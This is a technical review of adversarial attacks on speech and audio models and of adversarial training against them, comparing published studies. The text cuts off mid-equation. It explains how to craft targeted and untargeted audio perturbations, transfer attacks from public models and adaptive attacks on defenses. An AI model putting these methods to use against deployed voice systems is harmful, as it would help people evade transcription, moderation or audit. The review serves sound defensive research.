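# Adversarial training of speech recognition and audio classification models

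## How audio models are attacked and what adversarial training does

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each training step, a program slightly alters the training inputs in the way that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the correct answer anyway. Researchers developed the method on images in the mid-2010s and were applying it to speech by 2018. This report covers speech recognizers, which turn speech into text; keyword spotters, which detect short commands such as wake words; and sound classifiers, which label recordings as sounds such as a siren or a barking dog.

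An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In audio, these inputs can sound normal to a listener. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added faint noise to ordinary speech clips, keeping each one over 99.9% similar to the original. DeepSpeech, an open speech recognizer, then transcribed every clip as whatever phrase they had chosen.

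### From sound to transcript

A computer stores recorded sound as a list of numbers called samples. At 16 kHz, the usual rate for speech, one second is 16,000 samples, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 (many programs rescale these to run from −1 to 1). Most models convert the samples into features first. A typical system, as described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, starting one every 10 milliseconds, and measures each frame's energy in perhaps 80 or 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception, and the logarithms of the energies are called "log-mel" features. Some newer models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, instead use a stack of learned filters to turn the raw samples into one vector every 20 milliseconds.

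The calculation from audio samples to model output is differentiable, or a programmer can make it so. Most attacks use the resulting gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if any one sample changed slightly. Some researchers perturb the samples and others perturb the features, and perturbation sizes on the two scales are not comparable. The frames used to compute features also overlap, so an altered table of features may not correspond to any sound that a loudspeaker could play.

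A keyword spotter or sound classifier outputs one probability per label, and training lowers the negative log probability of the correct label. Training a model to produce transcripts is harder because the training data doesn't mark which audio frames belong to which letter.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets around this with a network that outputs, for every frame, a probability for each letter and for one extra symbol, the blank. Choosing one symbol per frame gives an alignment. To read an alignment as text, merge repeated letters and then delete the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the word "dinner": merging alone would reduce it to "diner", but a blank between the two n's keeps them apart. Many alignments collapse to the same word, so the probability of a transcript Y given audio X is a sum over all of them:

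P(Y | X) = Σ (over alignments A of Y) Π (over frames t) p(aₜ | X)

Training lowers −log P(Y | X) for the correct transcript. Computing this probability requires summing over an enormous number of alignments, which dynamic programming does efficiently by reusing the partial sums that alignments share.

An attention decoder, such as the one in OpenAI's Whisper recognizer, produces the transcript one token (a letter or piece of a word) at a time. It predicts each token from the earlier tokens and a weighted mixture of the encoded audio, recomputing the weights at every step. The training loss is the sum of −log p(correct token) over the transcript. During training, the decoder usually receives the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing). In use, it relies on its own earlier predictions instead, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the transcript.

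The standard score for a recognizer is the word error rate (WER):

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the correct transcript)

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a telephone call whose correct transcript has 13 words. The recognizer replaced six of them ("upstairs" became "stores"), dropped one, and inserted three extra words. Ten errors over 13 words is an error rate of 76.9%.

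Because WER counts insertions, it can exceed 100%, and under attack it often does. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) pushed a medium-sized Whisper model to 164.2% on Arabic speech. They traced such high rates to the decoder, which responded to corrupted audio by repeating itself or producing fluent text unrelated to the recording. A Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, for example, came out as a subtitle credit. CTC models made more local errors, mostly swapping or losing letters and breaking words into fragments. Models with the same WER can therefore fail in quite different ways, and a fluent wrong transcript is harder for a reader to notice than a garbled one.

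### Building a perturbation

Here x denotes the input, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights and L(θ, x, y) the training loss. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the model fail on x + δ while satisfying ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any single input value and ε is a fixed limit called the perturbation budget.

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images:

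x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each input value raises the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by ε in that direction in a single step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. PGD-7 takes seven such steps, and each one requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

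PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM, but it may not be when run for only a few steps. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) used both methods to push two recognizers toward random wrong phrases, with ε = 0.01. On DeepSpeech 2, FGSM raised WER from 10.9% to 77.9%, and PGD-7 raised it to 97.5%. On a more modern Transformer recognizer, WER reached 65.3% under FGSM but only 22.6% under PGD-7. When the researchers retrained the Transformer without label smoothing, a routine technique that softens the training targets, WER reached 58.6% under PGD-7 and 22.2% under FGSM. A low error rate under a few PGD steps can therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model.

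Speech papers often replace the fixed ε with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the average power of the speech with that of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( P(x) / P(δ) ) decibels

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter perturbation. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 decibels, which limits the perturbation to about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech. The ε that corresponds to a given SNR depends on how loud the recording is. Decibel figures are not always comparable across papers, because Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the speech instead of comparing average powers.

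Neither number measures whether a person would notice the perturbation, and two perturbations with the same ε can differ greatly in audibility. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used auditory masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides a quieter one, to place perturbations where the speech covers them. A study with human listeners confirmed that the results were effectively imperceptible. Some attacks do not apply the ε limit to individual audio samples at all. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes one that alters an internal representation of the speech and then resynthesizes the audio from it.

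### What the attacker aims for and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces an output the attacker chose beforehand. FGSM and PGD can be used for both. In a targeted attack, they compute the loss on the attacker's chosen output and step down its gradient instead of up.

Making a model output a chosen sentence takes much more work than making it transcribe speech wrongly. Carlini and Wagner ran up to 5,000 optimization steps per clip, minimizing both the size of the perturbation and the CTC loss on the target phrase. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the permitted loudness and continued. They succeeded on every pair of clip and phrase they tried, with perturbations on average 31 decibels below the speech. Each example took roughly an hour on one graphics card, or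 a few minutes when run in batches. Żelasko and colleagues used shorter attacks aimed at particular phrases, which almost never produced those phrases but still ruined the transcript. They therefore report three scores separately: clean WER on unattacked speech, ground-truth WER under attack against what the speaker said, and target WER against what the attacker wanted. An attacker who wants a specific phrase needs a low target WER, but a high ground-truth WER is enough for one who only wants to ruin the transcript.

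I think untargeted attacks on speech recognition matter once they push WER toward 100%, because someone who wants to escape content moderation, keyword search or an audit log needs only an unusable transcript. Carlini and Wagner thought these attacks usually uninteresting, since turning "sentence" into a misspelling gains an attacker little, but Nafez and colleagues disagree. Untargeted tests also demand more of a defense. A model that kept the correct transcript under every allowed perturbation would also stop targeted attacks, but blocking one chosen phrase may still leave the transcript as nonsense.

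Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model as well as in their goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and uses them to compute gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and then plays the result to the target. Other attacks need no weights at all. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) made a speech classifier output a chosen label 87% of the time without knowing its parameters or architecture.

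Perturbations transfer better between closely related models. Żelasko and colleagues found little transfer between their two recognizers, which differed greatly in design. But many organizations fine-tune a public model (train it further) on their own data, and Nafez and colleagues found that keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gave such models very little protection. Perturbations built using only the public models raised average WER on the undefended fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%.

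An adaptive attack is designed with the defense in mind. Żelasko and colleagues, for example, defended DeepSpeech 2 by training it with random noise and resynthesizing all incoming audio through a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from its spectral features. PGD with ε = 0.01 produced a WER of 32.1% when the attacker ignored the vocoder and 76.7% when the attacker computed gradients through both the vocoder and the recognizer.

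Attackers can also imitate a defense. Nafez and colleagues gave attackers increasing amounts of information about one defended Polish speech recognizer, a fine-tuned Whisper model with a clean WER of 12.0%. The table below shows the results.

| What the attacker uses to build the perturbation | WER under attack |
|---|---|
| The public model only | 24.2% |
| A surrogate trained with the same defense on other data | 44.1% |
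| A surrogate trained with the same defense on the same data | 48.6% |
| The defended model itself (white-box) | 57.5% |

The same model at the same SNR limit looks fairly robust in the top row and very vulnerable in the bottom one, so a robustness figure means little unless the attacker is also specified.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the data as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

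minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer minimization is training, which updates the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed input, with the correct label unchanged. Each update makes the old perturbation out of date, so the search starts again.

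If the inner search were perfect and the remaining loss small, no perturbation within ε could fool the model on those inputs. A perfect search is infeasible for deep networks, so FGSM and PGD approximate it. The case for PGD is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would also be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small images and does not exclude rare, much worse perturbations that PGD fails to find. Even after robust training, their best network for classifying small color photographs was right only 46% of the time under the strongest attacks.

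Adding random noise during training is a poor substitute for the inner search. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an 89.4% error rate on FGSM examples for a normally trained network. Training with random changes of ±ε to every pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a model can learn to tolerate them without learning to resist changes in the one direction that causes errors.

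Adversarial training methods differ in how much clean data they use. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally, whereas the min-max formula uses only the attacked inputs.

### A detector with three inputs

A keyword detector might multiply three features by the weights w = (2, −1, 1), add the results to get a score, and report the keyword when the score is above zero. If a clip containing the keyword has features x = (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), its score is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the detector correctly reports the keyword.

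The attacker now applies FGSM with ε = 0.15 to lower the score, decreasing the features with positive weights and increasing the one with a negative weight. This gives x′ = (0.05, 0.25, −0.05). The new score is 0.1 − 0.25 − 0.05 = −0.2, so the detector misses the keyword. The drop of 0.6 equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.15 × 4. For a linear model, no perturbation that changes each feature by at most ε can lower the score further, so a single FGSM step solves the inner problem exactly.

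The outer step uses the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score of a clip that contains the keyword. One gradient step with learning rate 1 multiplies the input by 1/(1 + eˢ) and adds the result to the weights. At s = −0.2 that factor is 0.55, so the update adds 0.55 × (0.05, 0.25, −0.05). The table compares this with an ordinary update on the clean clip, where the factor is 0.40. The last column uses a new attack on the updated weights.

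| | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, −1, 1) | 4.00 | 0.400 | −0.200 |
| After an ordinary update | (2.08, −0.96, 1.04) | 4.08 | 0.424 | −0.188 |
| After an adversarial update | (2.03, −0.86, 0.97) | 3.86 | 0.417 | −0.163 |

The ordinary update raises the clean score more, but it also enlarges the weights, which lets the next attack change the score more. The adversarial update shrinks the weights overall. After six adversarial updates, the score under attack is just above zero and the weights are near (2.16, −0.21, 0.84). The second weight is close to zero because the second feature has a value of only 0.1 and an attacker can shift it by 0.15, which makes it unreliable. A real detector must also reject clips without the keyword, and if it needs the second feature to do so, making it robust will reduce its accuracy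 somewhat.

The same arithmetic shows why long inputs are vulnerable. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, with n features and an average absolute weight m, the attack moves the score by ε · m · n. In the example, ε = 0.1 is enough to cancel the score of 0.4. If the clip is stretched to 30 features with the same average weight, and the added features have values near zero because they cover silence, ε = 0.01 is enough. By contrast, the typical effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n.

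A second of audio has 16,000 samples, so the effect could be large, but only if the model's weights per sample don't shrink as clips get longer. In a model that averages over time, they do shrink, and the growth disappears. Evidence from real recognizers is mixed. Carlini and Wagner found that longer source phrases were easier to turn into a given target, but that each extra character in the target needed about 0.1 decibel more distortion. The two effects roughly offset each other.

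### Other methods with the same name

Speech papers also use "adversarial training" for two methods that involve no attack on the input. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to tell where a recording came from, such as a quiet room or a noisy street, using the recognizer's internal features. The recognizer is trained to produce features that make this second network fail. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates audio while another learns to distinguish it from real recordings. Neither method searches for the worst perturbation within ε, and there is no particular reason to expect either to make a model resistant to PGD.

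Żelasko and colleagues use "adversarial training" in a single paper for both training on perturbed data and the GAN procedure behind their vocoder. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) reserve the term for the domain-adversarial method and call their own approach data augmentation, although it is adversarial training in the min-max sense. For each small batch of speech, they update the model on the original features, compute FGSM perturbations against the current weights, and update again on the perturbed features with the original labels.

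## Training speech recognizers on FGSM and PGD examples

Because a speech recognizer outputs a whole sentence, training it on adversarial examples involves choices that do not arise with a classifier. Researchers have to decide which loss the attack should increase, whether to perturb the audio samples or the features computed from them, and how much clean speech to keep in the training data. Published studies differ on all three points, so their error rates are hard to compare directly.

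### Which loss the attack increases

The simplest approach treats every frame as a separate classification problem. Sun and colleagues (2018) trained a network to assign each frame to one of about 2,000 senones, short segments of speech sounds. A conventional recognizer had aligned the transcripts with the audio, so every frame had a correct label and FGSM could increase the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct senone).

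CTC needs no such alignment. The attack increases −log P(Y | X), and the dynamic programming that computes this loss also gives its gradient. At each frame, the gradient depends on the difference between the probability the network gives a symbol and the probability-weighted share of correct alignments that have the symbol at that frame. A perturbation built from this gradient therefore works against all the likely alignments at once. *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *MixPGD* (Huq, Zhang and Hu, 2023) both attack this loss, and *MixPGD* adds a second term to it.

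Sun, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*, extended the method to attention decoders by applying FGSM to the cross-entropy summed over every token in the transcript. With teacher forcing, this loss does not account for the later errors that one wrong token can cause, so the attack's objective differs slightly from the final WER.

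The 2019 study also tried a method that needs no transcript, local distributional smoothness, from Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. The attack looks for the small δ that most changes the model's own output distribution:

maximize over δ: KL( p(· | x, θ) ‖ p(· | x + δ, θ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training reduces this divergence, so the model gives similar outputs for x and x + δ whether or not those outputs are correct.

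Sun and colleagues tested their 2019 models on Mandarin speech with ordinary background noise. On the noisy test set of AISHELL-1, a public Mandarin corpus, the character error rate fell by 18.4% relative to normal training. It also fell on the clean test set. On the larger AISHELL-2 corpus, the reductions were 7.0% to 12.2%, and the benefit shrank as the training data grew and covered more environments. These figures don't measure how the models would perform against an attacker.

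### Perturbing features or waveforms

In 2018, Sun and colleagues perturbed spectral features, which is easy because the gradient only has to be computed back to the network's input. The resulting perturbations do not closely match any audio an attacker could play. Their network took 11 neighboring frames at a time, so each frame appeared in up to 11 overlapping inputs and could receive a different perturbation in each.

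Perturbing the waveform requires carrying the gradient through the feature calculation as well. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) did this for a model that identifies who is speaking, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*. They wrote the log-mel calculation as a fixed, differentiable first stage of the network, so that FGSM and PGD could alter the audio samples directly. An attack can still work when a step has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner built perturbations that survived MP3 compression by computing the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged, though the perturbations had to be about 15 decibels louder.

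If the features are natural logarithms of energy, a feature perturbation of 0.3 raises the energy in a frequency band by about 35% or lowers it by 26%, whether the band is loud or almost silent. A waveform perturbation has the same amplitude limit throughout the recording, so it barely changes the log energy of a loud vowel but can change that of a pause by several units. Training on feature perturbations of 0.3 therefore does not expose a model to the large changes that a waveform attack can make in quiet passages.

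Feature attacks also weaken when converted to audio. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) computed FGSM perturbations on features and then inverted the feature extraction to get audio. The recognizers made fewer errors on the reconstructed audio than on the attacked features, but more than on clean speech. The log-mel calculation discards information, so the inversion can't reproduce the attacked features exactly.

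Better resynthesis has since made feature attacks more practical. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used a neural vocoder, and its feature attacks scored higher on automatic measures of speech quality than attacks that perturb the entire waveform. A defense against only small changes to audio samples would not cover these attacks, because resynthesis can change the samples a lot while the speech still sounds natural.

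Qi and colleagues add perturbations in a third place, inside the network. They start from SpeechLM, a pretrained model whose lower layers turn audio into a representation of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language). They freeze those layers, add a random starting perturbation to the representation, take one gradient step and clip the result to ε = 0.01. The upper layers learn to handle the altered representation, but the frozen layers process only clean recordings during training and could magnify a perturbation in the audio before it reaches the upper layers. Qi and colleagues aimed for accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of recording and did not test the model under attack.

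### Mixing clean and attacked speech

The min-max formula trains only on attacked inputs, but most speech studies keep some clean ones. Jati and colleagues fill half of each batch with clean clips and half with attacked clips, and minimize

(1 − w) · L(θ, x, y) + w · L(θ, x + δ, y)

with w = 0.5. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement*, give the attacked part more weight, 0.66. Their main interest was a network that cleans up speech before DeepSpeech transcribes it, but adversarial training accounted for most of the gain. On recordings altered to produce the phrase "open the door", it cut WER from 85.9% to 19.4% without the clean-up network, and to 17.2% with it.

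When Huq and colleagues tested their recognizers against untargeted attacks, the drop was smaller, about 40 points at most. This is probably partly because a perturbation tuned to one exact phrase is fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that adding slight random noise to a minimally perturbed recording was enough to stop the recognizer from producing the target phrase. Retraining the recognizer could disrupt such a perturbation just as easily.

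In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues use attacked speech much more sparingly. They train normally for five epochs (passes through the data). For the next five, they add an attacked copy to a batch with 5% probability. Over the whole run, about one batch in forty includes attacked speech.

| Study | Loss attacked | What the attack alters | ε in training | Use of clean speech |
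|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2018 | Frame cross-entropy | Spectral features | 0.1 or 0.3 | One update on clean speech, then one on attacked speech |
| Kürzinger and colleagues | Attention, with or without CTC | Log-mel features | Random, 0 to 0.3 | Every batch; attacked copies added to 5% of batches after epoch 5 |
| Jati and colleagues | Speaker cross-entropy | Waveform | 0.002 | Half of every batch |
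| Qi and colleagues | CTC | Phoneme representation | 0.01 | None in the printed algorithm |
| Huq and colleagues | CTC plus a label-free term | Unclear | 0.00004 | None in the printed algorithm |

The description of mixPGD is inconsistent about whether the model trains on clean samples. Huq and colleagues write that adversarial training uses both clean and attacked samples, and that they created as many attacked samples as originals, but their algorithm updates the weights on the attacked samples alone.

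### Label leaking

FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label by a fixed rule, so the perturbation may follow a pattern specific to that label. During adversarial training, the model can learn to classify examples by this pattern and ignore the real content. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) named this effect label leaking. An image classifier trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and between 86% and 89% of images attacked with FGSM. When the attack did not use the true label, accuracy was lower on attacked images (72% to 73%) than on clean ones (77.3%), as expected.

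Kürzinger and colleagues try to avoid label leaking by building perturbations from the model's own transcript of the clean recording instead of the correct one. The weight update still uses the correct transcript. This is a weak safeguard because, by the end of training, their models transcribed about four words in five correctly on new talks, so most of the text used to build the perturbations was correct anyway. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking in image models when the attack had no access to the true labels, and attributes it to one-step adversarial training in general.

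PGD training seems to avoid label leaking. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits Mądry and colleagues with this finding, and suggests that FGSM causes label leaking by producing too narrow a range of examples for the model to learn from.

Speech recognizers have shown little sign of label leaking so far. Label leaking would result in a lower WER on attacked speech than on clean speech. In Huq and colleagues' experiments, the FGSM-trained model had a WER of 40.2% under FGSM and 33.7% on clean speech. There are many more possible transcripts than image labels, which may make a transcript harder to encode in a faint perturbation.

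### Single-step training with CTC and attention

Kürzinger and colleagues used a hybrid recognizer, in which a CTC layer and an attention decoder share one encoder and both contribute to the transcript. They questioned whether an attack should sum the attention loss over the whole sentence, since the gradients of different words could dilute each other. An attack on a few tokens might disturb the decoder enough to cause errors in the tokens that follow.

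The static window method applies FGSM to the loss on only a short run of tokens. On a synthetic recording of "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful", the attack targeted three tokens starting at the fourth. The recognizer output "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". The attack corrupted the words near the window, but the decoder still finished the sentence correctly.

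The moving window slides along the sentence and combines the results:

δ = ε · sign( Σ over windows i of gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₁ )

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the tokens in window i, and ‖gᵢ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. Dividing by this sum gives each window the same influence, so a few words with steep gradients can't dominate. On a recording of the "Peter Piper" tongue twister, the moving-window attack produced the transcript "huter reperber picked a pick of piggle pebpers", with errors through to the end. The character error rate was 54.3%, compared with 41.3% for FGSM on the CTC loss.

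To attack both parts of the recognizer, they combined the two perturbations:

δ = (1 − ξ) · δ_attention + ξ · δ_CTC

With ξ = 0.5, the character error rate on "Peter Piper" dropped to 34.8%, lower than for either attack alone. The formula suggests that averaging the two perturbations weakened the attack. Each perturbation changes every feature by exactly +ε or −ε, so their average changes a feature by the full ε where the signs agree and leaves it unchanged where they disagree. If the signs agreed only half the time, half the features would stay unchanged. Adding the gradients before taking the sign would have changed every feature by the full ε.

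For adversarial training, they used the moving window with four tokens and a step of two, and drew ε at random between 0 and 0.3 each time. They trained one model on attention-only perturbations and another on combined perturbations, using over 200 hours of recorded talks from the TEDlium v2 corpus. The table gives WER on test talks attacked with the attention-only moving window at ε = 0.3.

| How the recognizer forms the transcript | Published baseline | Trained on attention attacks | Trained on combined attacks |
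|---|---|---|---|
| Attention decoder only | 89.1% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| Attention and CTC | 89.9% | 56.8% | 58.6% |
| Attention, CTC and a language model | 92.2% | 58.3% | 59.9% |

Adversarial training lowered WER by 24 to 34 points on perturbed speech and slightly on clean speech. The baseline's errors were mostly wrong words in transcripts of about the right length, with few of the repeated phrases that attention decoders can produce under attack. Both adversarially trained models did better when decoding also used CTC. This improvement may overstate their robustness, because the test perturbations targeted only the attention decoder and left the CTC layer partly protected.

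The comparison also has a serious flaw because the models differ in size. The baseline, which Kürzinger and colleagues took from the ESPnet speech toolkit, has 50 million parameters, with four encoder layers of 1,024 units. The adversarially trained models have 14 million, with two encoder layers of 512 units. The study has no 14-million-parameter model with ordinary training, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the adversarial examples.

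Routine changes to a recognizer can change these numbers just as much. Removing label smoothing from the Transformer that Żelasko and colleagues tested cut its WER under FGSM by 43 points, but the model was not more robust, because PGD-7 then did far more damage. A 34-point gain against a single-step attack could have a similar cause.

Kürzinger and colleagues also do not specify whether they computed new perturbations for each model. If they generated one attacked test set from the baseline and tested all three models on it, the adversarially trained models faced only a transferred attack. Even taken at face value, a WER of 57% is too high for a usable transcript.

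### Feature scattering

PGD training is still used for small speech tasks. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), for example, applies it to a model that recognizes single spoken Arabic letters. Much of the research on multi-step training has focused on changing the loss that the attack maximizes.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, proposed a label-free loss for images. Attacks that use labels push every example toward the model's current decision boundary, which can leave other weaknesses untouched. Feature scattering instead pushes a whole batch of examples away from where the clean batch lies in the network's output space. It measures the distance between the two batches by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto the other:

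D = minimum over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos( f(xᵢ), f(x′ⱼ) )

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for clean example i, f(x′ⱼ) is its output for perturbed example j, and Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved between them. In a batch of n examples, these amounts sum to 1/n for each clean example and for each perturbed example.

Suppose a batch has two clips, and their perturbed versions are at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the originals. The optimal plan pairs each perturbed clip with its own original, so D = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the perturbations instead moved each clip exactly onto the other's original, the optimal plan would pair them crosswise and D would be zero. To increase D, the attack therefore has to move the batch as a whole away from the original clips, because swapping them has no effect.

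The distance and its gradient are both zero when the perturbed batch equals the clean one, so the attack has to start from random noise. After the attack, Zhang and Wang update the weights on the perturbed examples with the correct labels, as in ordinary adversarial training.

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, applied feature scattering to speech. The task was to identify 251 speakers from audio perturbed by up to ε = 0.002. Training with feature scattering alone gave 53.2% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 75.6% for ordinary PGD training. They then trained on an attack that maximized a sum of three losses: cross-entropy, feature scattering, and a margin loss that compares the correct speaker with the most likely wrong one. This raised accuracy to 78.8%, slightly above ordinary PGD training.

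### MixPGD

Huq and colleagues applied the same idea to speech recognition. The attack in mixPGD adds the CTC loss to the optimal-transport distance, with equal weight (β = 1):

x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + ε · sign( ∇ₓ [ L_CTC + β · L_OT ] )

The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each clip, repeats this step several times, and updates the weights to lower the CTC loss on the noisy clips.

The paper does not explain how the distance was adapted to speech recognition. A speaker classifier outputs one vector per clip, so comparing clips is simple, but a recognizer outputs a vector for every frame, and clips differ in length. Huq and colleagues write the cost as a single cosine distance between the outputs for a clean clip and its perturbed version. If they compared each clip only with its own perturbed version, the method would lose the relationships between clips that feature scattering is meant to use.

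They trained five versions of one recognizer, a network of convolutional and recurrent layers, on LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. The models are all the same size, so the comparison is fairer than the one by Kürzinger and colleagues. The table shows word error rate (WER). In the last row, the attacker computed the perturbations using a different recognizer.

| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training | Feature scattering | mixPGD |
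|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 48.7% | 40.2% | 39.2% | 39.1% | 35.1% |
| PGD-20 | 69.7% | 40.3% | 39.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| PGD-100 | 75.6% | 40.5% | 41.0% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| PGD-50, transferred | 46.4% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 29.4% |

All four defenses greatly reduce WER under the white-box PGD attacks, and mixPGD has the lowest WER in every row. It leads PGD training by 4.3 points under PGD-20 and by 4.1 points on clean speech, where its WER is 29.0% against 33.2%. The PGD-20 attack adds about 6.4 points to the WER of the PGD-trained model and 6.3 points to that of the mixPGD model. MixPGD thus seems to produce a more accurate recognizer with about the same robustness to attack.

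The gain depends on the choice of distance. Replacing optimal transport with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gave a WER of 40.1% under PGD-20, no better than plain PGD training. The researchers report one figure per model and don't report variation between runs, so it's hard to know how stable this difference is.

The feature-scattering model did worse under the transferred attack (58.7%) than under white-box PGD-100 (47.6%), although a white-box attacker knows more. It even did worse than the undefended model. This pattern usually points to gradient masking, in which training makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness. The white-box figures for feature scattering are therefore probably too low. MixPGD shows the normal order, with 29.4% under the transferred attack and 35.4% under the white-box attack, so this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking.

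The undefended recognizer was also easy to damage, since it had no language model to repair small mistakes and its word error rate on clean speech was already 28.8%. Under PGD-100, the word error rate was 75.6% but the character error rate was only 24.2%, up from 11.3%, so many of the wrong words must have been misspellings that a reader could still make out.

### How small the perturbations were

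Huq and colleagues set ε to 0.00004 but don't make clear what it limits. They call x the audio input, which suggests the waveform, but they also say that the recognizer takes mel-spectrogram features.

If ε applies to a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, it equals 1.3 steps on the 16-bit scale of −32,768 to 32,767, so the attacker could change each sample by little more than the smallest amount an ordinary audio file can store. Jati and colleagues measured an SNR of about 30 decibels at ε = 0.002 on the same corpus. A limit 50 times smaller raises the SNR by 34 decibels, to roughly 64. Nafez and colleagues allowed attacks with an SNR as low as 27 decibels, which permits about 5,000 times as much perturbation power.

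If ε applies to the features, it is 7,500 times smaller than the 0.3 that Kürzinger and colleagues used, though the two feature scales may differ. Whether or not it does, the experiment covers only very small perturbations. Huq and colleagues justify their choice by citing a similar size in Jati and colleagues, but the 2020 preprint of that study used 0.002 for its main results and nothing below 0.0005. Recent tests also use larger budgets, such as the range of 0.0001 to 0.02 for the PGD attacks in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026).

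The mixPGD algorithm, as printed, does not keep perturbations within the stated limit, ε. It starts by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, which is two and a half times ε, so about 69% of the values begin outside the limit. Zhang and Wang clip the perturbation back to the limit after every step, but mixPGD does not. The step size is also unclear, because the formula uses ε while the description of the experiments gives ε/4. Without clipping, 20 steps could move a value by five times the limit if the step size is ε/4, or twenty times if it is ε.

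The test attacks probably included clipping. Otherwise PGD-100 could have moved each value 25 times as far as the budget allows, and it would be surprising for the defended models to do almost as well against it as against FGSM. But if only mixPGD training omitted clipping, that model was trained on larger perturbations than the other defended models, which alone might explain any difference between them. Releasing the training code or reporting the largest perturbation reached in training would show whether mixPGD training exceeded the budget.

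### Why FGSM training kept up with PGD training

In the mixPGD experiments, FGSM training worked about as well as PGD training. It was 0.7 points behind against PGD-20 attacks and 0.6 points ahead against PGD-100. This makes FGSM attractive, since it needs only one attack step per update.

The size of the perturbations is a likely reason. For a small δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

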